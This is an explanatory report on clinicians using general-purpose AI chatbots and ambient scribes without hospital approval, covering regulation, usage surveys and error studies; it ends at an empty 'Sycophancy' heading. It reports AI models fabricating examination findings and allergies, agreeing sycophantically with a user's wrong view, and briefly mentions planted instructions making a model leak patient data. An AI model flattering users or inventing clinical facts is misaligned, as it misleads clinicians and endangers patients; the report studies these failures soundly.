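# Governing general-purpose AI tools that clinicians adopt without hospital approval

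## The tools, and the checks a hospital normally applies

Doctors and nurses use general-purpose AI models to draft notes and letters, look up evidence and think through cases. Developers build these models for many tasks, such as writing, coding and translating, rather than for one stated medical use. Some clinicians use a tool that their hospital chose, tested and paid for, while others open an account themselves and start using it. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026) applies the term "shadow AI" to physicians' use of unauthorised AI tools and systems. A plainer term is "unapproved use", meaning any use of an AI tool for work without the organisation's approval. It is common enough that Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, describe physicians as adopting these tools faster than health systems can evaluate them.

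Approval matters because most of the checks that protect patients from bad equipment start when a manufacturer makes a claim about a product or a hospital buys it. Clinical governance, the arrangements by which a healthcare organisation is accountable for the safety and quality of its care, is based on the assumption that the organisation knows what its staff are using.

### How the software produces text

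Most of these tools use a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* describes such models as "sentence continuation engines". For example, if a sentence about a patient with untreated prostate cancer stops after "the PSA", a blood marker for that cancer, the model calculates which words are likely to follow and gives "is raised" a high probability. The model adds a word, or a piece of one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

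*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* explains that the model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers, so that tokens with related meanings have similar vectors. A mechanism called attention then weighs which earlier parts of the text matter most for the next token. This helps the model treat "bank" as the side of a river if a fisherman appears earlier in the sentence, or as a business if a customer does. Developers then train the model further towards the kinds of answer people prefer, which helps turn a text predictor into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions.

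Rader and Brownstein note that models optimised for diagnostic reasoning have outscored clinicians on complex real-world case reports. But predicting text does not include checking it against the patient's record or a published guideline, and a wrong sentence can read as smoothly as a correct one. A product has to add that check, for instance by searching the literature and attaching citations.

An ambient scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the note or letter. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) calls this ambient voice technology, or AVT. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes two stages. Speech recognition software first turns the recording into a transcript and labels who spoke. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a structured note, typically under the headings subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what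 the clinician finds), assessment and plan. NHS England, which leads the health service in England, says in its guidance for hospitals adopting these tools, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, that some products also draft referral letters, suggest clinical codes or fill in parts of the patient record.

The language model works mainly from the transcript, not the audio, so a transcription error in the first stage passes into the note. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of how scribes cope with background noise, criticises the usual measure of transcription quality, the word error rate, because it gives equal weight to a harmless missing "um" and an altered clinical detail that can be catastrophic. The second stage can add errors even when every word of the transcript is right. NHS England gives the example of a patient's hypothetical remark being recorded in the note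 as a confirmed diagnosis.

### Four kinds of product

Consumer chatbots, such as the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are made for the general public. Anyone with an account can use them, and a clinician can open one on a phone without asking anybody at work.

Other chatbots are made for clinicians. They may add searches of medical sources, citations and ready-made prompts for tasks such as referral letters. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version that is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. Clinicians sign up without an employer's involvement, using a national provider number and a licence check, and can personally sign the agreement that must be in place before anyone enters identifiable patient information. A chatbot made for medicine can therefore enter a hospital as a consumer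 chatbot does, through one person's account. OpenAI offers organisations a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, with central administration. *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, which the company published in November 2026, announces additions to that product, including agents that operate other healthcare software on the user's behalf.

Stand-alone scribes come from specialist suppliers such as Heidi Health, Tandem and Tortus. All three were among the 30 companies on NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* in October 2026. A hospital can connect a stand-alone scribe to its electronic patient record. Otherwise, staff copy the text across by hand, which NHS England warns introduces errors and can leave a note in the wrong patient's record.

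AI features also appear inside software that the hospital already owns. In February 2026 Epic, a supplier of electronic patient record systems, released a built-in scribe that listens during the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders for the clinician. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a more general assistant inside the office software that many hospitals use, and it can draw on the public web and on any email or file that the user has permission to see. NHS England's document *Microsoft 365 Copilot* allows the assistant for administrative work but not for clinical decisions, and warns that language models can "introduce new functions unintentionally". The hospital approved the original software, perhaps years earlier, but may not have approved the features added since.

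Whether any of these products is approved depends on the employer. The East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI) User Guide* (2026) for staff lists Microsoft Copilot Chat and Teams Premium as the approved apps and explains how to request another. A doctor there who used Gemini for work in February 2026 was using an unapproved tool, though the same use would have been routine in a hospital that had approved it.

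### A scribe that the hospital buys

An English hospital that wants a stand-alone scribe for its outpatient clinics first checks whether the law treats the scribe as a medical device. This depends largely on the scribe's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotion. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, takes the view that a scribe is not a device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, but is one if it also suggests diagnoses.

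The supplier then hands over its clinical safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a health IT system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The national registry collects suppliers' evidence, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation.

To give its own approval, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, prepares a safety case for its own clinics, keeps a hazard log and assesses the risks to personal data. It also trains staff and requires them to review each note before anyone acts on it.

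Assessing benefit means judging whether the scribe is worth having, and the registry requires suppliers to show real-world benefit in the NHS setting they propose. Health technology assessment (HTA) is a fuller, structured review of a technology's clinical effect, cost and wider consequences, used to inform decisions about adoption or payment.

Once the scribe is in use, staff report safety concerns through the hospital's incident system, which feeds a national database of patient safety events. If the scribe is a medical device, it is also subject to vigilance, the reporting and investigation of incidents involving devices in use.

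If a tool is not a medical device, the regulator's steps in this sequence no longer apply, but the hospital's still do. In July, NHS England and the MHRA reminded hospital chief executives in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that hospitals remain responsible for deploying scribes safely.

### A question typed into a personal account

In the same hospital a doctor is about to discharge an older patient whose kidney function has worsened during the stay. The doctor is unsure which tablets to stop and when to repeat the blood test. The doctor pastes the history, blood results and drug list into a personal chatbot account, leaving out the patient's name, then reads the reply and writes the discharge letter.

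| Check | What normally sets it going | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Device status | A manufacturer's stated medical purpose, or a hospital's purchase | Never starts: the supplier offers a general chatbot and the hospital is buying nothing |
| Supplier's safety documents | The hospital's request before it buys | Never starts: nobody asks for them |
| Hospital approval | A proposal to deploy a product | Never starts: no hazard log or training covers the use |
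| Assessment of benefit | A decision to adopt or pay | Never starts: nobody compares the doctor's discharges with and without the chatbot |
| Incident reporting | Somebody notices harm or a near miss | Can start, if somebody notices the error and connects it with the chatbot |

If the MHRA's reasoning about scribes also applies to chatbots, the doctor's question does not make the chatbot a medical device either, because misuse by a user does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose. The national guidance on scribes offers little help with the equivalent case, in which a clinician records consultations on a private app. NHS England lists staff who bypass local approval among the risks, but says the guidance is not meant for people who use tools outside their organisation's supervision.

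University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Copilot Chat launches* sets out a confidentiality rule that many doctors would recognise: entering patient information into Copilot Chat is a data breach, which staff must log in the incident system. The rule covers what staff type in, so bad advice from the chatbot about kidney tablets is not a breach, and an incident report about what was typed need not mention it.

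The only remaining checks are the doctor's own reading of the reply and whatever a pharmacist or general practitioner happens to catch later, without knowing that a chatbot was used for the letter. The reply may contain a fabrication (often called a hallucination), a statement found nowhere in the conversation, the record or any real source, such as a reference to a guideline that does not exist. It may also contain an omission, meaning that clinically important information is missing. For example, it may list the tablets to stop but leave out the repeat blood test. If the doctor wrote that continuing the blood pressure tablet seemed fine, the model may agree because of sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user's stated view even when it is wrong. The doctor may miss these errors because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

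### Behavioural failure and fixed products

Bad answers of this sort are behavioural failures, meaning harmful or misleading outputs from software that is running as built. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give an example in *One note in three* from scribes already in use. A clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two different products recorded it as care delivered. They saw this error in only one consultation.

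Nothing had broken in either product. If the scribe had crashed and lost the recording, that would have been a software fault. If the recording had reached someone with no right to hear it, that would have been a privacy breach. If an outsider had planted instructions in a document that made the model reveal patient data, a risk NHS England also describes, that would have been a cyberattack. These categories can overlap, since an attacker may want the model to write something false, but the evidence differs. A crash usually leaves an error message or an empty note, and an intrusion often leaves traces in access logs.

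*Beyond WER* calls behavioural failures "deceptively well-formatted" and warns that they can slip past standard clinical checks. To find one, somebody has to compare the note with what people said in the room. That may soon become impossible, because NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

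Checks designed for fixed products also work less well for language models. A hospital that tests an infusion pump can expect it to behave the same way on the ward. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, and clinicians can ask it almost anything, so a test before purchase covers only a small sample of what it will later produce. The MHRA also acknowledges that generative products sometimes act outside their intended purpose, with or without prompting from the user.

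Suppliers also update the underlying model or its instructions. A model update can alter the tool's behaviour without any visible change in the product, and a safety case written for the old version may no longer describe the new one. In their July letter, NHS England and the MHRA asked boards to make sure that contracts for scribes give the hospital rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including model updates. The hospital has no contract for the doctor's personal account, and would probably never learn that the model had changed.

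## How unapproved tools enter clinical work

A hospital can control what it buys and, to some extent, what runs on its own computers. Many AI tools reach clinical work without going through the hospital's purchasing process or its computers. Whether the IT department, a practice manager or nobody could have noticed a tool depends largely on how it came into use.

### Five ways in

The simplest route is a personal chatbot account on the clinician's own phone or laptop. *Silent Cyber Threats* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes doctors and nurses across Canada using public chatbots to write notes, translate discharge summaries and summarise patient data. A filter on the hospital's network cannot stop a phone that uses a mobile connection. In June 2026 Israel's Health Ministry blocked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on computers connected to government hospital networks. *Israel blocks hospital AI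 tools* (Hadar, 2026) quotes a hospital physician who gets round such blocks by carrying a laptop, and who uses chatbots for presentations and grant applications but not for diagnosis. Shahar Shelly, who directs neurology at Rambam Health Care Campus, told Hadar that a doctor who wants a chatbot's advice will upload the patient's details from a phone, through a channel that nobody monitors. These are the views of a few doctors about a week after the block, and nobody had measured use before and after it.

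Scribes can arrive in the same way, since the only hardware they need is a phone or laptop with a microphone. A supplier can offer a free trial directly to one doctor, who tries the scribe in a morning clinic and keeps using it if it works. Because the trial is free, nobody else sees a purchase order. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports that GPs often choose tools based on colleagues' experience or direct marketing from AI companies. In a small practice, the doctor trying the scribe may also be one of the partners who would have to approve it, so a trial can turn into adoption without anyone deciding to adopt it. By 2025, scribes were in wide enough use that NHS England told organisations to stop using those that did not meet its standards.

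A third route is the free platform that any clinician can join by proving their profession. The largest example is OpenEvidence, an American service that searches the medical literature and writes answers to clinical questions. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), users sign up with the number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, and drug and device companies fund the service through advertising. As with ChatGPT for Clinicians, sign-up checks the user's profession and does not require the hospital's involvement.

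Software already in use can also gain AI features, as with Epic's built-in scribe and Microsoft 365 Copilot. A nurse who finds a new button in the hospital's own record system can reasonably assume that somebody has approved it. If nobody has, the gap is in the hospital's approval process, and the nurse has broken no rule. Hospital administrators can often switch such a feature off, which gives them more control than they have over personal accounts. Free platforms also add features, but administrators cannot switch those off. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* reports that the platform added a scribe function in August 2025, which let a doctor who had joined to search the literature record consultations with the same login.

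AI assistants connected to a calendar or mailbox need the user's permission only once. They can then read each new invitation or email and act on it, for instance by joining a video meeting, recording it and circulating a summary. Other people in the meeting never chose the tool, and the person who connected it may have forgotten about it. In Ontario, a note-taking assistant joined a hospital's virtual rounds through the calendar of a doctor who no longer worked there.

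### How many clinicians use them

The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked about AI in the college's 2025 member survey. Of the 2,108 practising GPs who answered, 28% used AI in their work: 13% used only tools their practice supplied, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. About 15% of the GPs therefore used tools their practice had not supplied. Men were more likely than women to use tools they had obtained themselves (15% against 8%).

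That 15% is probably the nearest figure for unapproved use in British general practice, but a practice may allow a tool it does not supply. Whether a tool is allowed also depends on the area. Fisher (2025), in *AI*, notes that some integrated care boards, the bodies that plan local NHS services in England, encourage practices to test AI tools, while others forbid their use.

Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and her colleagues asked UK GPs whether they used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in clinical practice. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that 25% did, up from 20% in 2024. Among the users, 35% wrote documentation with it, 27% used it for differential diagnosis (working out which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms) and 24% used it for treatment or referrals. Some 95% had received no professional training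 in it, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use. The 85% does not measure unapproved use, because an employer that has not encouraged a tool may have banned it, tolerated it or never considered it.

The two British surveys disagree less than they seem to about clinical decisions. Fisher, who directs research and policy at the Nuffield Trust, writes that support for clinical decisions is not currently a common use and that documentation is by far the most common. Blease's 27% is a share of users, which is about 7% of all GPs. That is a small minority, though still several thousand doctors.

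In December 2025, a pollster for the information company Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 people online in the United States, half of them care providers and half administrators, and asked directly about unauthorised tools. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports that 17% had used an unapproved tool and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Because administrators made up half the sample, the 17% is not a rate for doctors and nurses. Sources disagree about what the survey's other headline figure, 40%, measures. Wolters Kluwer describes it as the share who had encountered an unauthorised tool at work, and Healthcare Dive as the share who were aware of colleagues using one. EMARKETER describes it as the share who had seen one but not used it, which would bring the total who had encountered such tools to 57%.

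A survey for Imprivata, which sells access management software, asked 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) first reports that 72% of the leaders said their organisations had deployed agents without formal IT approval, but later that 72% said this happened occasionally. In the same survey, 28% said their organisation had deployed agents and 44% that it was running pilots, which also adds up to 72%. If all these figures are shares of the same 250 people, the first version would mean that practically every organisation with an agent had bypassed its IT department, so the second seems more likely. The leaders were describing their organisations' deployments, not individual clinicians' use of apps.

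Usage logs do not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In October 2026 researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published an analysis of OpenEvidence's logs in *JAMA*. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over the whole period 952,008 US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent 271 million queries, an average of about 285 each. The researchers used a language model to classify the queries and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis 13.9%. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians acted on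 them or whether patients did better.

These logs record very widespread individual use, but not how much of it broke an employer's rules. ICT&health reports that Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Other hospitals have built the same tool into their record systems. In December 2026 the company offered that integration free to every US health system (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes a patient-data agreement with the institution itself (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). A doctor could therefore break policy at one hospital by using a tool that another hospital officially provides.

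Two qualitative studies describe in more detail how people use these tools. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* analyses free-text answers that 357 physicians gave between December 2023 and January 2024. Only physicians who already used AI could take part, and the questionnaire did not ask about unauthorised tools. It asked how AI had changed their work, what would make that work easier, why they had decided to use AI and what hindered wider adoption. The researchers noticed only while coding the answers that physicians were describing tools their employers had never procured, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They then restarted the coding. One physician had entered a de-identified history, examination findings and test results and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another had turned complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. Since everyone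 in the sample used AI, the study cannot show how common these practices are, and the answers predate most of the products now on sale.

The independent researcher Júlia Keserű led a European study with Liberties, a civil liberties network, and published it on 24 November 2026. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that her team interviewed more than 50 hospital staff, academics and patient advocates, who described doctors under pressure entering identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini for help with diagnosis or record-keeping. This is useful evidence that the practice exists in European public hospitals, but it does not show how common it is, and not all of those interviewed were clinicians. The study was also more likely to find privacy problems than wrong answers from the tools, because its aim from the start, according to Simon and Day's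 *Safe AI For Patients*, was to improve accountability for personal data in clinical AI.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Source | People counted | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of General Practitioners | 2,108 UK GPs | Any use of AI at work | 28% |
| Royal College of General Practitioners | The same GPs | Use of at least one tool the GP obtained independently | 15% |
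| Uppsala University | UK GPs | Use of generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US providers and administrators | Own use of an unauthorised tool | 17% |
| Wolters Kluwer | The same staff | Encountering an unauthorised tool at work | 40% |
| TechTarget, on Imprivata's survey | 250 US healthcare leaders | Organisations where agents go into use without IT approval, at least occasionally | 72% |
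| Harvard Medical School | US users of OpenEvidence | Monthly active users of one platform in June 2026 | 703,265 people |

The figures in this table measure different things, so they do not support the conclusion that unapproved AI is far more common in American hospitals than in British general practice. Figures for "AI use" include tools that the employer supplied. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports a figure of this kind for American doctors and does not cover whether the tools were approved. Awareness of other people's use can be much higher than use itself. If one doctor on a ward of ten openly uses a chatbot, use is 10% but awareness can approach 100%. The Imprivata figure counts organisations, and a single unapproved agent may be enough for an organisation to be counted.

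"Unapproved" has no fixed meaning. The Swedish researchers counted a tool as shadow AI if it had neither passed the assessment that European law requires of medical devices nor gone through the employer's procurement. A certified scribe that a doctor brought in alone would fall outside that definition, though it would count as unapproved use here. The British figure of 15% and the American figure of 17% are similar but measure different things. The first counts GPs who found their own tools, while the second counts clinicians and managers who knowingly used something unauthorised. Surveys may also underestimate unapproved use, because some people will not know that they have broken a rule and others may be reluctant to admit it.

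Some of the sponsors sell the approved alternative. Healthcare Dive notes that Wolters Kluwer offers its own AI product for clinical decisions, and that Imprivata's business is controlling access to hospital systems. *Free, open and unaccountable*, a warning about general-purpose AI from Elsevier, a publisher that also sells clinical reference products, reports that about half of clinicians use an AI tool for work. These interests probably affect which questions get asked and which answers make the headline, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Publishers can also have commercial ties to the free tools. The AMA's article mentions that the JAMA Network, whose main journal published the OpenEvidence study, licenses its content to OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School describes the study as federally funded.

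### Why staff use them

The most common reason for using unapproved tools is to save time. In Blease's survey, 71% of users said generative AI reduced their workload. Healthcare Dive reports that more than half of the administrators and 45% of the providers in the Wolters Kluwer survey gave faster work as a reason for using unauthorised products. Only about 88 of the 518 respondents had used one, so if only users were asked, these percentages come from a few dozen people in each group. A senior GP in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups estimated that a scribe saved about an hour of administration a day, and Fisher writes that GPs use the time they save to go home earlier and see their families. A ban removes that saving, and an approved tool will struggle to replace the unofficial one if it is slower to open or use, or if the rules require checks that take up most of the time saved.

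Slow approval is a separate problem. The Royal College of General Practitioners says adoption clashes with slow NHS bureaucracy. Hospital managers in Keserű's study found the European rules on data and AI burdensome and often contradictory, and European health start-ups struggled to get compliant tools into public hospitals. If a hospital takes a year to decide, its staff will have formed habits by then. The hospital can shorten its own queue, or give a quick provisional answer for uses such as drafting a presentation, but it cannot simplify national or European law. Faster decisions usually rest on less evidence, and Keserű warns that simplifying the rules could weaken patients' rights.

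Nearly 40% of administrators and 27% of providers in the Wolters Kluwer survey said that the unauthorised tool worked better or that no approved one existed. These two situations call for different responses. If no approved tool exists, the hospital needs to provide one. The Swedish physicians said they lacked an overview of a patient's medication, a prediction of risk when intensive care begins, and reminders about tests and annual visits. If staff avoid an approved tool, buying more licences will not help until the hospital finds out what the unauthorised one does better. However, clinicians who are not given a tool do not always find their own. GPs in deprived areas, where practices were less likely to provide AI, also used less of it overall than GPs in affluent areas (27% against 35%).

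Doctors also use these tools for questions outside their own field. Anupam Jena, the Harvard physician and economist who was corresponding author of the *JAMA* study, named this as one of its two main findings, and several of the Swedish physicians used ChatGPT for rare conditions or symptoms they found hard to interpret. Doctors have always looked up what they do not know, but with an unapproved tool the clinician's own knowledge is often the only check on the answer, and it is weakest on these questions. A hospital that tests a tool by asking cardiologists about cardiology will learn little about how safely a surgeon can use it for the same questions. Faster access to specialist colleagues may also reduce the demand.

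Curiosity accounted for more than a quarter of providers' answers in the American survey, compared with 10% of administrators'. Several of the Swedish physicians had programmed their own tools, and one used them to get information quickly before making decisions. A home-made tool has no supplier to provide a safety case, and it may not appear on any list of products to block. The hospital will probably learn of it only if the person who built it feels safe mentioning it, which is a practical argument for the supervised testing environments that the Swedish study recommends.

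Some staff do not know the rules. Only 29% of providers and 17% of administrators in the Wolters Kluwer survey said they were aware of their organisation's main AI policies, and the company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, suspects that many of those providers were thinking only of the rules on scribes. Clear instructions would help these staff but would do less for a doctor who knowingly breaks the rules. The Swedish researchers suggest that doctors do this because they benefit immediately, while the legal and security risks build up slowly and fall largely on the organisation.

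## How general-purpose models fail in clinical work

Most of what these tools produce is good, which helps explain why clinicians keep using them. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and reviewers often prefer them. In the outpatient trial *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes for the same appointments. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5), though with 18 pairs that difference may be due to chance.

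Chatbots have also done well in some tests. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and a 2026 revision covers models up to GPT-5.5. Following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In a randomised study for the same project, 101 generalist physicians wrote better management plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources.

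Models' error rates should therefore be compared with those of clinicians working unaided. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research estimating that a note written by a person contains at least one error and four omissions on average.

### Fabrication

Language models predict likely words, and under the "examination" heading of a note template, the most likely words are examination findings, even if nobody examined the patient. Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and two of the products documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

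Gaps in the audio had a similar effect. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed that entry might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible and was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

Fox and colleagues counted such errors by using an AI model to propose candidates and a panel of models to try to rule each one out. At least one error remained in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no access to the patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%. A physician author confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample.

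Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check every sentence in 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. The clinicians found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), or about two fabrications for every five notes. They judged that 84 of these could have changed the patient's diagnosis or management. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

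Chatbots can also build on a false detail in the question. In 2025 Omar and colleagues tested this by planting invented facts in clinical cases. A blog post by the software company Respan reports that models repeated or elaborated on the planted fact in up to 83% of cases, and still did so in 44.2% with a one-line instruction meant to prevent it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, argues that the test does not mimic real use because the researchers misrepresented the cases on purpose. A clinician could still introduce a false detail by accident, for example by pasting in another patient's blood result.

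Some wrong answers misapply real medical information. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, the model repeatedly suggested giving cancer patients zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years, which is a schedule used for osteoporosis. Three of the four experts called the advice incorrect and one called it a hallucination, so hallucination counts depend on who reviews the answers. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to raw counts because they give a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equal weight, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

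*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the independent American patient safety organisation ECRI, describes errors by general-purpose chatbots. ECRI asked one whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current back out of the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI also reports that chatbots have invented body parts and recommended unnecessary tests.

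ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first among health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic systems. The ranking reflects which hazards ECRI's experts judge most urgent, not which are known to cause the most frequent or severe harm, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI left out chatbots designed for health, such as OpenEvidence, so its examples provide little information about those products.

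### Omission

A model writing a summary has to predict which details the reader will need and leave out the rest. Some details may be lost before the audio is even transcribed. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes experts' concern about lossy compression, in which software discards sound it classes as unimportant.

In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so a later reader would not know what the advice was for. All 53 findings of this kind came from a single product, across 22 consultations and both of its note templates, probably because of how it structures its notes. In other cases, a scribe left out an allergy status that the clinician had asked about and the patient had given.

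The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for its health services. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes. Seventeen of the 20 approved products missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for the supplier's presence in Ontario, and a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

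Fabrications are more likely to be serious than omissions, but omissions are much more common. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of fabrications (84) and 16.7% of omissions (286) as major. A hospital that checked those notes only for fabrications would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the chatbots that Wu and colleagues tested. For the study, experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. Leaving a repeat blood test out of a discharge plan, as in the earlier example of the patient with worsening kidneys, is an omission of this kind. However, the scoring was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the chatbot's answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which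 a doctor might arrange without being told.

Software does not yet catch omissions reliably. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes and tested whether AI checkers detected the omissions. The more sensitive of two methods they developed flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

### Wrong attribution and lost negation

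An AI scribe has to turn a dialogue into statements about one patient. "Any swelling?" followed by "yes, both knees" becomes a single line whose meaning depends on one short word and on who said it. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note recorded the patient as denying both. In another, the note attributed the maternal grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, which could change an assessment of inherited risk.

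Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Asgari and colleagues counted 191 fabrications, of which 56 were negations, meaning that the note contradicted what somebody had said. These appeared mostly in the plan, where a colleague may act on them without having heard the conversation.

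AI scribes can also record plans as facts. One recorded that an ECG (a heart tracing) had already been done in the clinic, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. The same product listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

A tool with a low overall error rate can still make serious errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound to take medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. In one of these errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

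### Why the error rates differ

| Study | What it tested | Fabrication | Omission | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 450 notes | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 84 major fabrications, 286 major omissions |
| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe in 2024, 356 notes | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | 5.3% of notes had an error posing a serious risk |
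| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 approved scribes, two recordings each | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 products | Not graded |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes in 2026, 565 notes | 29.3% of verified errors were additions | 15.4% of notes | 476 of 617 graded errors were critical |

These studies count different things, so their figures do not show which tool is safest. The figures also depend on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same set of possible errors, it confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample were judged to contain an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

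Taylor and colleagues studied notes from real clinics. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They had no quality concerns about 68% of the rated notes, but 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, about 400 notes in the whole pilot would contain such an error, though the physicians did not choose the rated notes at random and were rating notes from their own visits.

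Suppliers can fairly object that much of this evidence is old. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, said that the Ontario tests concerned scribes from 2024 and that better systems had since appeared, though he added that scribes probably still hallucinate (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). Fox and colleagues' results from June and August 2026 support that last point, but they cannot show how much scribes have improved, because nobody ran the older products through the same test. The Ontario results may also overstate how well the products performed, since suppliers generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have processed a recording several times.

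### Sycophancy

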